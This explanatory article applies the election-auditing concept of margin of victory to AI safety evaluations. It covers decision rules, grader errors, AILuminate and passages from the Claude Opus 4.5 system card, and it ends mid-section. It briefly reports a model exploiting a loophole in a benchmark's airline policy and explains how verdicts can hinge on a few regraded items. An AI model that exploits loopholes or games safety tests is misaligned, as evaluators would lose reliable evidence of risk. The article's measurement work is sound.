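# Margin of Victory in AI Safety Evaluations: How Few Graded Items Could Reverse a Pass or Fail

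## How graded items become a safety verdict

An AI safety evaluation is a test or set of tests that a developer, government institute or outside laboratory runs on an AI system to judge whether some risk from it is acceptably low. Many evaluations consist of hundreds or thousands of separately graded test cases, but the people who rely on them mostly want to know whether the risk is below the danger threshold. An evaluation's margin of victory is the smallest number of grades that would have to change to reverse that verdict. The term comes from election auditing, where the margin is measured in votes. What the margin means for an AI system depends on what is graded, who grades it, and how the grades are combined into a verdict.

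### From item to verdict

At the end of 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a simple limit of this kind. It had built an internal set of benign and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a model was fit to deploy only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

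In such a test, a tester sends the model a question and records the response, and the two together make one item. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, gives the item a label such as "answered" or "refused", called the grade. The score is the share of "answered" grades, and the threshold is 1 in 20. A stated decision rule turns all the grades into a verdict, here by comparing the score with the threshold. The verdict is favourable if it places the risk below the threshold, and unfavourable otherwise.

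Usage varies a little. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, reserves "test item" for the question alone and calls each attempt at it a trial. Testers who run several trials per question need a rule for combining the results into one grade. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a security firm's report on an OpenAI model, counts a challenge as solved if the model solved it at least once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all of k trials succeed. If the trials are independent, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one of three trials, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding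 in all three.

Most safety tests use binary grades. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use the proportion of binary outcomes as their main or only measure. They object that this ignores severity, because a mild lapse and a usable weapon recipe each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm. This is a fair criticism of what the score means, but binary grades make it easier to count how many grades would have to change to reverse a verdict, because each grade can change in only one way.

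### Passing an item and passing the evaluation

xAI's restricted questions test harmful behaviour. Each unsafe response counts against the system, and a well-behaved system collects few of them. The same framework also set a limit on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie; there the dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2.

In tests of dangerous capability, by contrast, each solved task counts against the system. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in one suite of offensive hacking tasks, 7 of 11 long scenarios in another, and all 22 medium and hard challenges in a third. Solving all 22 is the strongest evidence of risk that the third suite can produce. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, yet a safety assessor may rate GPT-5 worse because GPT-2 could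 not have helped design a weapon.

The word "pass" can mislead here, so it is clearer to call items safe or unsafe, solved or unsolved, and to keep "favourable" and "unfavourable" for the verdict. The effect of a grading mistake also depends on whether solving an item counts for or against a favourable verdict. Anthropic mentions a flaw that auditors found in Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests assume a particular path, an agent can do the work and still fail. In an ordinary benchmark this unfairly lowers the agent's score, but in a dangerous-capability test it makes the system look safer than it is.

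### Decision rules

Five types of rule are common, sometimes in combination.

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Count or rate limit | Favourable if at most 25 of 500 responses are unsafe |
| Statistical bound | Favourable if the results rule out, with 95% confidence, a true unsafe rate of 5% or more |
| Zero failures | Favourable only if none of the 500 responses is unsafe |
| All or some of several tests | Unfavourable if the system exceeds the limit on any two of three hacking tests |
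| Comparison with a baseline | Favourable if the system solves fewer tasks than human professionals do |

When the limit is a rate, even the wording of the inequality can change the number of unsafe responses allowed by one. On 500 questions, "at most 5%" allows 25 and "less than 1 in 20" allows 24.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the statistical bound as a hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the system's true failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the system only if the results reject that assumption. This caps the chance of certifying a system that should have failed, typically at 5%. Under a plain limit of 25 in 500, by contrast, a system whose true unsafe rate is exactly 5% would pass slightly more than half the time. Some acceptable systems will fail the stricter rule.

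A zero-failures rule is easy to state, and one changed grade undoes a favourable verdict. Rules that combine several tests are harder to state precisely. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant lists three tests under cybersecurity (capture-the-flag puzzles, a benchmark called CVE-Bench and a simulated network) and four under biological and chemical risk. A developer could combine such results by formula, but people often do it by discussion. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evaluations of two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, and determined that neither reached the "High" threshold in any of three risk categories.

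A verdict that compares a model with a baseline needs results for both. Under its 2025 framework, xAI relied on ordinary refusal training against cyberattacks because outside assessors had placed its models below a human professional in offensive skill. Irregular rated GPT-5.6 Sol slightly stronger than an older model, GPT-5.5. When the baseline is also measured with graded items, errors in its grades can change the verdict too.

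At the highest stakes, a numerical rule seldom settles the verdict alone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a research non-profit's survey of twelve companies' policies for severe risks, identifies xAI and the coding company Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. xAI has since moved towards the majority. The section on accepting risk in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains no 1-in-20 limit, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". An outsider cannot work out from a count of grades when a committee would have changed its mind, but the count still applies to any single test with a stated threshold that the committee saw.

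### Graders and their errors

The usual grader for code is a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether other software works as intended. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, counts a solution as correct only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. Unit tests are fast and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Human raters handle such answers better but are slow and expensive. Most large tests of harmful behaviour therefore use a language model as the judge, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria for each grade. A model judge can read thousands of free-form responses, though it may grade the same response differently a second time. The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

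A grade is wrong if it differs from the reference grade, which is the grade that the best available check would give. Sometimes the reference grade is open to argument. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem. The benchmark recorded a failure, but Anthropic thought the customer had got a better deal.

Two rates, measured against reference grades, describe a grader's errors. The missed-failure rate is the share of truly unsafe responses that the grader marks safe. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly safe responses that it marks unsafe. (Feng and colleagues use the true positive rate, which is one minus the missed-failure rate, and the false positive rate, which is the false-alarm rate.) The two rates have different denominators, which are far apart in safety testing. Suppose 10 of 500 responses are truly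 unsafe. With a missed-failure rate of 20%, the grader misses 2 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, it wrongly flags about 4 of the 490 safe responses. It therefore marks about 12 responses unsafe, so its total is off by only about two even though about six grades are wrong.

Sampling error would remain even with a flawless grader, because 500 prompts are a small sample of what users might type, and another 500 would give a somewhat different count. NIST, the US standards institute, addresses this in its report AI 800-3 with statistical models that estimate accuracy beyond the particular questions on a benchmark. Adding prompts reduces sampling error but not the grader's error rates. A standard statistical bound accounts only for sampling error and treats every recorded grade as correct. Feng and colleagues designed their method to correct this by estimating the grader's two error rates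 on a small human-labelled set and adjusting the threshold to match.

### AILuminate: one grade from 12,000 prompts

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a large-scale example of how graded items become a safety verdict, and its designers have been open about their choices. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official test of 12,000 confidential prompts, with 1,000 for each of twelve hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. A panel of language models marks each response as violating or not violating a written standard, and people check a small share of the results. The score is the percentage of violating responses.

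That score determines which of five grades a system receives. "Excellent" requires at most 0.1% violating responses. The other four grades depend on the system's score divided by a reference score. The reference is the worse score of the two best-performing models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of 0.5 or less gives "Very Good", above 0.5 but below 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, but it wanted a single top-level grade because non-technical users face yes-or-no decisions about whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use.

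The panel's designers tried above all to keep down the missed-failure rate, which they call the false-safe rate. Most of the models they test have had safety training and seldom misbehave, so nearly all the information about a model's safety comes from rare violations, and a grader that overlooks them would make an unsafe system look fine. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this priority leads to a high false-alarm rate, so the panel probably reports more violations than there are. They respond that the same bias affects the reference models, which substantially reduces its effect on the grades.

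That answer is only partly right, because false alarms add a similar amount to both scores and so pull the ratio towards 1. A system with a true violation rate of 1%, against 4% for the reference, has a ratio of 0.25 and clearly earns "Very Good". If the panel catches every violation but also wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, the recorded scores become about 4% and 6.9%, the ratio rises to 0.58, and the grade drops to "Good". The "Excellent" grade is not based on a comparison with the reference. With one response per prompt, it allows 12 violations in 12,000 responses, and a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would on average record 24 violations for a system that committed none. Ghosh and colleagues name evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and warn that a result's error band can span more than one grade.

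### Five hundred prompts

In a smaller example, a company sends a system 500 prompts that ask for harmful help and sets a limit of 5% unsafe responses. Its grader marks 12 responses unsafe, or 2.4%. If the verdict depends only on whether the count is within the limit of 25, the system passes.

The company might prefer a stricter rule and require the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate, roughly the highest true rate that is plausible given the results, to be below 5%. For 12 unsafe responses in 500, that bound is about 3.9%, so the verdict is still favourable. It would have stayed favourable with up to 16 unsafe responses.

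Either way, the decision to deploy depends on 488 grades of "safe", most of which no person may have checked. Some of them could be wrong, so it matters how many of the 500 grades would have to change to reverse the verdict.

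## The margin of victory, in elections and in graded evaluations

The same question applies to votes in an election, and it is easiest to answer when there are two candidates. Suppose one beats the other by 520 votes to 480. The winner leads by 40, but each vote that moves from the winner to the loser closes the gap by two, because it lowers one total and raises the other. Twenty changes make a tie at 500 each, and a twenty-first gives the loser a win by 501 to 499, so the margin of victory is 21 votes.

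Some definitions would make the margin 20. Xia, in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, treats a tie as a different result, so the margin under plurality voting (where the candidate with the most votes wins) is half the gap between the top two. The difference is a single vote, but it matters when margins are small. An evaluation's decision rule needs to state just as clearly what happens when a result is exactly at the limit.

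The margin is the smallest number of changes that could alter the result, so it describes the case where every change does the most damage. Xia points out that, for a rule with a single winner, the margin is at most k exactly when someone who could bribe k voters could unseat the winner. The margin is useful even when nobody suspects bribery. If officials in the 520–480 election know that they misread fewer than 20 ballots, the reported winner won, no matter which ballots they misread. If they misread 30, the result may still be right, since some of the errors may have cancelled out. The margin also determines how many ballots officials need to inspect in a risk-limiting audit, a check of randomly drawn ballots that limits the chance of confirming a wrong outcome.

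### When the last round misleads

In instant-runoff voting, which most Australian lower houses use, voters rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest first preferences drops out, each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next choice marked on it, and the count repeats until one candidate is left. The last-round margin, which is half the gap between the last two candidates, rounded up, is an obvious but sometimes badly wrong measure of how close the election was.

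Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections*, give an example with 136 ballots. Fifty-five voters rank only A, 25 rank C and then A, 41 rank B and then C, and 15 rank only C. On first preferences A has 55, B has 41 and C has 40, so C is eliminated. Of C's ballots, 25 pass to A and 15 name nobody else. A then beats B by 80 to 41, which gives a last-round margin of 20 (half the difference, rounded up). The true margin is 1, because if one of B's voters had ranked only C instead, B would have had 40 votes to C's 41 and been eliminated, all 40 of B's ballots would have passed to C, and C would have beaten A by 81 to 55.

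Real elections show the same effect. In the New South Wales seat of Balmain in 2011, the Greens finished 2,477 votes ahead of the Liberals, a last-round margin of 1,239. One round earlier, they had led Labor by only 775 votes. Labor was then eliminated, and most of its ballots passed to the Greens. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) shows that changing 388 ballots would have been enough to eliminate the Greens in that earlier round. In Lismore in 2015, the true margin was 209, compared with a last-round margin of 1,173.

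Such cases are uncommon. The last-round margin matched the true margin in 26 of the 29 American instant-runoff elections for which the 2015 paper gives exact margins, and in 88 of 93 seats in New South Wales in 2015. But the exceptions can't be identified from the last round alone, and many jurisdictions use the last-round margin to decide whether to recount.

### Computing the margin exactly

An exact method has to consider every order in which the candidates could have dropped out. Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, did this with a branch-and-bound search, which avoids examining most of the orders in full, and the 2015 paper made the search much faster. The search works backwards from the end of the count, starting with each losing candidate as the imagined winner, then adding the candidate who would have dropped out last, then the one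 before that. For each partial order, it calculates a lower bound on the number of ballots that would have to change to produce that ending. It also tracks the smallest number of changes known to alter the result, which starts at the last-round margin and falls whenever a complete order needs fewer changes. It discards any partial order whose lower bound is equal to or above that number. When no partial orders remain, that number is the exact margin.

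The new search is faster because it uses a tighter lower bound on the number of ballots that must change. A candidate can be eliminated only if they have no more votes than any remaining candidate, and simple counts of the ballots give the minimum number of changes needed to meet this condition. For the 2007 San Francisco mayoral election, which had 18 candidates, the older search had not finished after 12 hours, while the new one took 1.3 seconds.

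Xia proved that deciding whether an instant-runoff margin is 1 is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every election unless P = NP, which is considered unlikely. The proof builds on an older problem known to be NP-complete, deciding whether one additional voter could make a chosen candidate, C, win. Xia takes such an election with n − 1 ballots, inserts a new candidate, D, just below C on each of them, and adds n ballots that rank D first. D then has an outright majority by one ballot. Changing one ballot can make D lose exactly when adding one ballot to the original election could make C win, so a fast test for a margin of 1 would also solve the older problem quickly.

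Xia found that the difficulty of computing the margin depends on the voting rule. The margin is quick to compute for plurality, approval voting and the Borda count (which gives points by rank). For Copeland and maximin, which compare candidates in pairs, computing it is NP-complete in general but manageable when the margin is small. For instant-runoff voting, the difficulty comes from the number of candidates, not the number of voters, so the margin can usually be computed for ordinary elections.

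Margins are harder still to compute for elections that fill several seats. *Advances in STV Margin Computation* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2026) reports exact or nearly exact margins for many elections under the single transferable vote, the multi-seat relative of instant-runoff voting. For others it gives only lower and upper bounds, such as 319 and 11,078 ballots for the 2022 Senate election in the Australian Capital Territory. The lower bound is the useful one for an auditor, because it guarantees that changing fewer than 319 ballots could not have altered the result.

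When nobody can examine all the ballots, a random sample can be used to estimate the margin of victory. Dey and Narahari (2018), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, show that the required sample size does not depend on the number of voters. To estimate a plurality margin to within 10% of all votes, their formula requires about 3,600 ballots for 90% confidence and about 6,400 for 99%. (In their text, they give 3,600 for 99%.) Sampling is little help with a close safety verdict because the evaluator already has every grade, and 10% of 500 items is 50 grades, several times the margins at stake.

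### The definition for graded items

To carry the definition over, replace ballots with grades. An evaluation of n items produces a list of grades, g = (g₁, …, gₙ), and the decision rule V turns any such list into a verdict, V(g). For another possible list g′, let d(g, g′) be the number of positions in which the two lists differ. The margin is then

M(g, V) = min { d(g, g′) : V(g′) ≠ V(g) },

the smallest number of changed entries that gives a different verdict. If no list of grades would give a different verdict, the margin is infinite, and running the evaluation could not have told anyone anything.

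The most common rule limits the number of responses graded unsafe. Let u be that number and c the largest number the rule allows. Changing one grade changes u by one but not c, so the difference between them is not halved as it was with votes. A pass has a margin of c + 1 − u, because a count of exactly c still passes, and a fail has a margin of u − c.

In the running example of 500 prompts, c is 25 and u is 12, so the margin is 25 + 1 − 12 = 14. If the grader had found 30 instead of 12, the verdict would have been unfavourable, with a margin of 5.

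These two verdicts also differ in which grades could overturn them. Only "safe" grades that become "unsafe" could overturn the favourable verdict, so a sceptic would have 488 responses to reread, and changing any 14 of those grades would be enough. Only "unsafe" grades that become "safe" could overturn the unfavourable verdict, so a developer who disputes it has just 30 to reread. Likewise, in a test of dangerous capability, only "unsolved" grades that become "solved" could overturn a favourable verdict.

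### The running example under the stricter rule

The company's stricter rule requires the exact 95% upper bound to be below 5%. Because of how that bound is defined, this rule also amounts to a limit on the count.

Faust (1990), in *Tables of Confidence Limits for Proportions*, sets out the definition. The upper bound for k unsafe responses is the true rate at which a sample of that size would contain k or fewer of them with a probability of just 5%. The bound is therefore below 5% exactly when a system with a true rate of 5% would produce k or fewer unsafe responses less than 5% of the time. For 500 independent prompts that probability is

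P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(500, x) × 0.05ˣ × 0.95⁵⁰⁰⁻ˣ, summed from x = 0 to k,

where C(500, x) is the number of ways to choose x prompts out of 500. For k = 16 it is 3.4%, and for k = 17 it is 5.6%. Sixteen is therefore the largest count that passes, and the margin is 16 + 1 − 12 = 5.

Smaller choices within the rule, such as which formula to use, also matter. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in its statistics handbook, warns that the formula based on the normal distribution may be too inaccurate when failures are few. In this example, that formula would allow 18 unsafe responses. The table applies six rules to the same 500 grades.

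| Rule | Most unsafe responses allowed | Verdict with 12 unsafe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% unsafe | 25 | Favourable | 14 |
| Less than 1 in 20 unsafe | 24 | Favourable | 13 |
| 95% upper bound below 5%, normal formula | 18 | Favourable | 7 |
| 95% upper bound below 5%, exact | 16 | Favourable | 5 |
| 99% upper bound below 5%, exact | 13 | Favourable | 2 |
| No unsafe responses | 0 | Unfavourable | 12 |

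So a margin depends on both the grades and the rule, and quoting it without the rule is meaningless. The same is true of elections. *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Rivest, Shen and Xia, 2011) gives an example with 29 ballots, in which 10 voters rank A first and B second, 15 rank B, A, C, and 4 rank C, A, B. B wins under plurality with a margin of 3. B also wins under instant-runoff voting, but C is eliminated and its four ballots go to A, so B leads by only 15 to 14 and the margin is 1.

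The stricter rule gives the smaller margin because it requires more evidence for a favourable verdict, so 12 unsafe responses in 500 satisfy it with less to spare. A small margin under a strict rule can therefore reflect better evidence of safety than a large margin under a lax one. With 20 unsafe responses, the two rules would disagree. The verdict would be favourable with a margin of 6 under the plain count, but unfavourable with a margin of 4 under the exact bound.

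More items generally mean a larger margin. Xia proved that when voters draw their ballots independently from a fixed distribution that gives every ranking some chance, the margin under most common rules grows in proportion to the number of voters or, in evenly balanced races, only to the square root of that number. Graded items behave similarly. With 5,000 prompts and the same 2.4% of responses unsafe, the count rule would have a margin of 131 and the exact bound a margin of 105. The gap between the two rules grows only from 9 grades on 500 prompts to 26 on 5,000, because sampling error shrinks relative to the size of the test.

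### Zero-failure rules

Under a zero-failures rule, a pass has a margin of 1 whether the test has 50 items or 5,000, but the larger test provides much stronger evidence. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the exact 95% upper bound on the true rate of harmful outputs is 0.57% when there are none in 520 prompts and 0.14% when there are none in 2,100. A rule that required this bound to be below 1% would reflect the difference, since a clean record would have a margin of 2 on 520 prompts and 14 on 2,100.

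On a small test, a statistical rule can amount to an unstated zero-failure rule. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a check for false alarms in an evaluation method, with a tolerance of 20%. None of the 20 components set off a false alarm, the exact upper bound on the false-alarm rate was 13.9%, and the published verdict was "SAFETY CONFIRMED". One false alarm would have raised the bound to 21.6%, above the tolerance, so the margin was 1.

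### Weights, partial credit and repeated runs

Some evaluators give severe failures more weight than mild ones. Suppose a system passes if the total weight of its unsafe responses, S, is at most T. Changing the heaviest "safe" grades first reverses a pass with the fewest changes, so the margin is the smallest k for which S plus the k largest weights among the safe items exceeds T. For a fail, the margin is the smallest k for which S minus the k largest weights among the unsafe items is at most T.

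Weighting some prompts more heavily can greatly reduce the margin. Suppose 20 of the 500 prompts ask for help with weapons, and an unsafe response to one of these counts for 10 points, while an unsafe response to any other prompt counts for 1. The limit is 25 points. If all 12 unsafe responses are to ordinary prompts, the total is 12. Changing one grade on a weapons prompt raises it to 22, and changing a second raises it to 32, so the margin is 2 instead of the 14 it would be with equal weights. Because both changes must be on weapons prompts, random error is less likely to reverse the result than a margin of 2 suggests, and a reviewer can check those grades first.

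With partial credit, a single grade can move by more than one point. Suppose a grader scores each response from 0 (harmless) to 4 (fully harmful), the highest passing total is 100 points, and the recorded total is 48. The system would fail with 53 more points. Fourteen changes are enough if a corrected grade can go straight from 0 to 4, but 53 are needed if the grader is never wrong by more than one level. The definition above counts changed entries, so it gives 14. An evaluator with good reason to believe that large errors do not occur can also report 53.

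When each prompt is run several times, the margin also depends on how the response grades are combined. Suppose the company runs each of its 500 prompts five times and calls a prompt unsafe if any of the five responses is unsafe, and that 12 prompts fail. Changing one response grade is enough to make a clean prompt fail, so the margin is 14 out of 2,500 response grades. If a prompt instead fails only when most of its responses are unsafe, a prompt with no unsafe responses takes three changes, but one with two unsafe responses takes only one. The margin then lies between 14 and 42, depending on how many prompts nearly failed. In general, an evaluator can find the margin by counting the changes needed to flip each prompt's combined grade, then adding the smallest counts until enough prompts have flipped to reverse the result.

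People who see only the combined grades cannot make this calculation, and neither can testers who ran each prompt only once or twice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that, with few samples per prompt, roughly two-thirds of prompts showed no failures even for the model that failed more often, so prompts that fail occasionally looked the same as prompts that never fail.

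### Verdicts that combine several tests

A parliamentary election combines many seat contests into one result, and its margin can be much smaller than the popular vote suggests. In New South Wales in 2015, the Liberal/National coalition took 46% of first preferences against Labor's 34% and won 54 of 93 seats. It needed 47 for a majority, so losing eight seats would have ended its majority. Blom and colleagues computed the margin in each seat and added up the eight smallest, for a total of 10,398 votes out of 4.56 million, or about 0.2%.

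The same arithmetic works for a set of tests with separate items. Suppose a system has favourable results on three hacking tests, with margins of 4, 9 and 20. If the overall verdict requires all three to be favourable, its margin is the smallest of these, 4. If two unfavourable results are enough to make the verdict unfavourable, the margin is the sum of the two smallest, 4 + 9 = 13. If one favourable result is enough for a favourable verdict, all three would have to change, so the margin is 33. When the verdict is unfavourable and the rule requires every test to be favourable, every unfavourable result must be reversed, so the margin is the sum of those tests' margins.

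When tests share items, one changed grade may count in several of them, so the sum is only an upper limit. The exact margin is then the size of the smallest set of items whose regrading reverses enough tests. Finding it is in general as hard as computing the margin under the hardest election rules, although a computer can do so quickly for a handful of tests. One decision can also determine many grades, as when an answer key contains an error. The cluster margin counts these shared decisions instead of single grades.

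A verdict with more than two possible outcomes has a separate margin for each alternative. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules and asked whether the best one cleared a 95% accuracy threshold. A model passes if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, more questions are needed. The leading model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the verdict was undecided. It would have been a fail with two fewer correct answers and a pass with nine more.

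Epstein first set the threshold at 90%, then raised it after seeing earlier results, reasoning that a one-in-ten error rate is too high for rules that decide a subsidy or a vaccine. At 90% the verdict would also have been undecided, but the margins would have been almost reversed, with 11 changes needed for a fail and 4 for a pass. Epstein discloses the change and says that it made failing easier. Anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the grades is also partly choosing the margin, even with a good reason.

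### Comparing two systems

A changed grade closes a gap by one or two, depending on how the grader works. If a judge compares two systems' responses side by side and marks the safer one, each mark is a vote. Changing one closes the gap by two, so a result of 520 to 480 again has a margin of 21. If the grader marks each response separately, a changed grade affects only one total and closes the gap by one. For example, if a system must solve fewer tasks than human professionals, and it solves 19 while they solve 25, the margin is 6 because a tie would break the rule.

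When a grade depends on a ratio, changes on one side count more than changes on the other. AILuminate awards "Very Good" when a system's violation rate is at most half that of a reference. If the system had 100 violations and the reference had 240, the system would lose the grade with 21 more violations of its own or 41 fewer by the reference. The margin is the smaller number, 21.

A few grades can decide a comparison between two agents, even when the evaluation has hundreds of tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares an agent with its modified successor by looking at the tasks where only one of them succeeds. If these make up a share d of all tasks, and the new agent wins a share q of them, the difference between the two success rates is (2q − 1)d. Suppose the agents differ on 20 of 500 tasks and the new agent wins 15. Then d is 4%, q is 75%, and the new agent leads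 by 2 percentage points, or 10 tasks. If the higher score wins, 10 changed grades would be enough to erase that lead.

In a sign test, the probability that a fair coin would give 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, so the improvement is significant at the usual 5% level. If the new agent's attempts at two tasks that both agents solved are regraded as failures, it has won 15 of 22, the probability rises to 6.7%, and the improvement is no longer significant. One such change would raise the probability to only 3.9%, so the margin is 2. Regrading only tasks that the new agent had won would take three changes. The most damaging errors may therefore be in the tasks on which the agents agreed, which a reviewer has the least reason to check.

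### Removing and adding items

Sometimes ballots or graded items go missing, or are counted when they should not have been. Western Australia had to repeat its 2013 Senate election after a recount found that 1,375 ballots had disappeared. The relevant margin there was the number of additional ballots that could have changed the result. With double voting, it is the number that would have to be deleted. In the 520–480 election, removing 40 of the winner's votes makes a tie and removing 41 reverses the result, about twice as many as when votes change sides. Blom and colleagues adapted their exact search to handle both additions and deletions.

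For graded evaluations, the removal margin is the smallest number of items whose deletion reverses the verdict, and it can differ greatly from the ordinary margin. In the running example, deleting safe responses raises the unsafe rate slowly. Under the 5% limit, 261 of the 488 safe responses would have to be deleted before the 12 unsafe ones exceeded 5% of the remainder. Under the exact bound, 115 deletions are enough. If the rule had set its limit at 25 unsafe responses rather than a rate, no deletion could reverse the favourable verdict. Adding unsafe items reverses it with far fewer items, 14 under the 5% limit and 5 under the exact bound, the same numbers as when grades are changed.

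Small changes to the set of items can also turn a fail into a pass. With 17 unsafe responses in 500, a system fails under the exact bound. It passes if the tester discards one of the 17 items as badly worded, or adds six prompts that the system handles safely, since 17 in 506 is a pass. A tester who drops or adds items after seeing the grades should therefore report the verdict with and without the change.

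The ordinary margin, which counts changed grades in a fixed set of items, resembles measures in other fields. Medical statisticians use a similar count, the fragility index, for clinical trials. Robust statistics uses the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong.

### Staged verdicts

Many evaluations proceed in stages, and these can mislead in the same way as an instant-runoff count. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how many of 500 hacking tasks a model can solve, and treats more than 100 as dangerous. The result depends on the model's tools and instructions, so the laboratory first tries two setups on 60 pilot tasks. Setup A solves 41 and B solves 40. The laboratory therefore uses A's result on the main test, which is 60 of the 500 tasks solved. The verdict is favourable, and on the main test alone the margin looks like a comfortable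 41 tasks.

But suppose setup B would have solved 140. If two of A's pilot grades change from solved to unsolved, B leads 40 to 39, the laboratory uses B, and the verdict is unfavourable. The true margin is 2, or 1 if ties go to B. As in Balmain, the close contest came early and does not show in the final figures.

If the laboratory has run both setups on the main test, it can easily find the exact margin. It lists each route through the stages that ends in a different verdict, adds up the changes each route needs, and takes the smallest total. This is a small version of the instant-runoff search, and with only a few stages it needs no sophisticated algorithm.

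Often, however, the laboratory has not run setup B, because the pilot was meant to avoid that expense. Election officials can replay an instant-runoff count with a different candidate eliminated because the ballots already contain voters' later preferences, but the laboratory has no grades for a setup it didn't run. It can then say only that the verdict has a margin of at least 2, and it would have to run setup B to learn whether the margin is exactly 2.

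## Published safety verdicts that a few items could have changed

In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with a system card describing the tests behind the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports several results very close to thresholds the company had set in advance, and it openly explains how people then reached a decision. Both make it a good test case for the margin of victory.

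Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 had reached neither the AI R&D-4 nor the CBRN-4 capability threshold, and released it with AI Safety Level 3 protections. Both thresholds are part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's abilities. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

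Most of the tests behind that judgement are what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. If a model scores below a set level, testers can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score means only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. Rule-in evaluations set a higher bar, requiring a model to perform reliably on tasks that would themselves be a cause for concern. A few changed grades on a rule-out test can therefore remove an argument for safety without proving that the model is dangerous.

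### Two problems or sixteen runs

One rule-out test uses the 45 problems in SWE-bench Verified estimated to take a software engineer an hour or more. The threshold is a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials. Opus 4.5 solved 21 problems, and 2 more would have put it over the threshold.

But ten trials of 45 problems make 450 runs, each graded separately. If the average was exactly 21, the model succeeded in 210 runs and needed 226, a margin of 16 runs. Anthropic may have rounded the average, in which case the model succeeded in 205 to 214 runs and the margin is between 12 and 21.

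The two margins are similar as shares, at 4.4% of the problems and 3.6% of the runs. The choice of unit matters because a grading error can affect a single run or every run of a problem. A test that times out on a busy machine affects one run, and reversing the verdict would have taken 16 such errors, each causing a success to be graded as a failure. A badly written unit test, of which SWE-bench Verified has some, can reject correct solutions to the same problem in all ten runs. If the model had solved two such problems every time without getting credit, correcting the grades would add 20 successes, more than the 16 needed.

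The published figures are enough to work out how many bad tests could have changed the verdict. With 210 successes, there were 240 failed runs. If at least two problems account for eight or more failures each, regrading those two is enough. If the failures are spread as evenly as possible, every problem has five or six, and three problems must be regraded. The cluster margin, which counts shared grading decisions, is therefore 2 or 3 however the failures are distributed. For concerns about bad tests, this is the relevant margin, not the 16.

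The rule also makes no allowance for sampling error. If each problem counts as one attempt, 21 successes in 45 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 60%. A stricter rule like the one in the running example, which requires the exact 95% upper bound to be below 50%, would allow at most 16 solved problems. Opus 4.5 would have failed that rule by a margin of 5. Ten trials remove some of the noise in that calculation, but not the noise from having only 45 problems.

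Still, solving two more problems would probably not have changed any safeguard. The test is for a lower "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic wants Level 3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reaches that checkpoint, and Opus 4.5 already had that security.

### Results without item grades

Four other results in the card are close to a threshold or hard to compare with one, and Anthropic published less of the information needed to calculate their exact margins.

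| Test | Result | Threshold | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research suite 2 | 0.604 | 0.6 | Number of tasks, their weights and scores |
| Virology trial, protocol scores | 1.97 times the control group's | More than 2 times | Number of participants, their scores |
| Virology trial, critical failures | Average of 5.8 out of 18 | Below 4.5 | Number of participants |
| Short computational biology tasks | 3 of 6 above their lower bounds | None stated for the six together | Rule for combining the tasks |

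The research suite tests whether a model can carry out scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects. The model crossed the threshold, so the suite could no longer rule out AI R&D-4. The score is a weighted average, with partial credit on every task.

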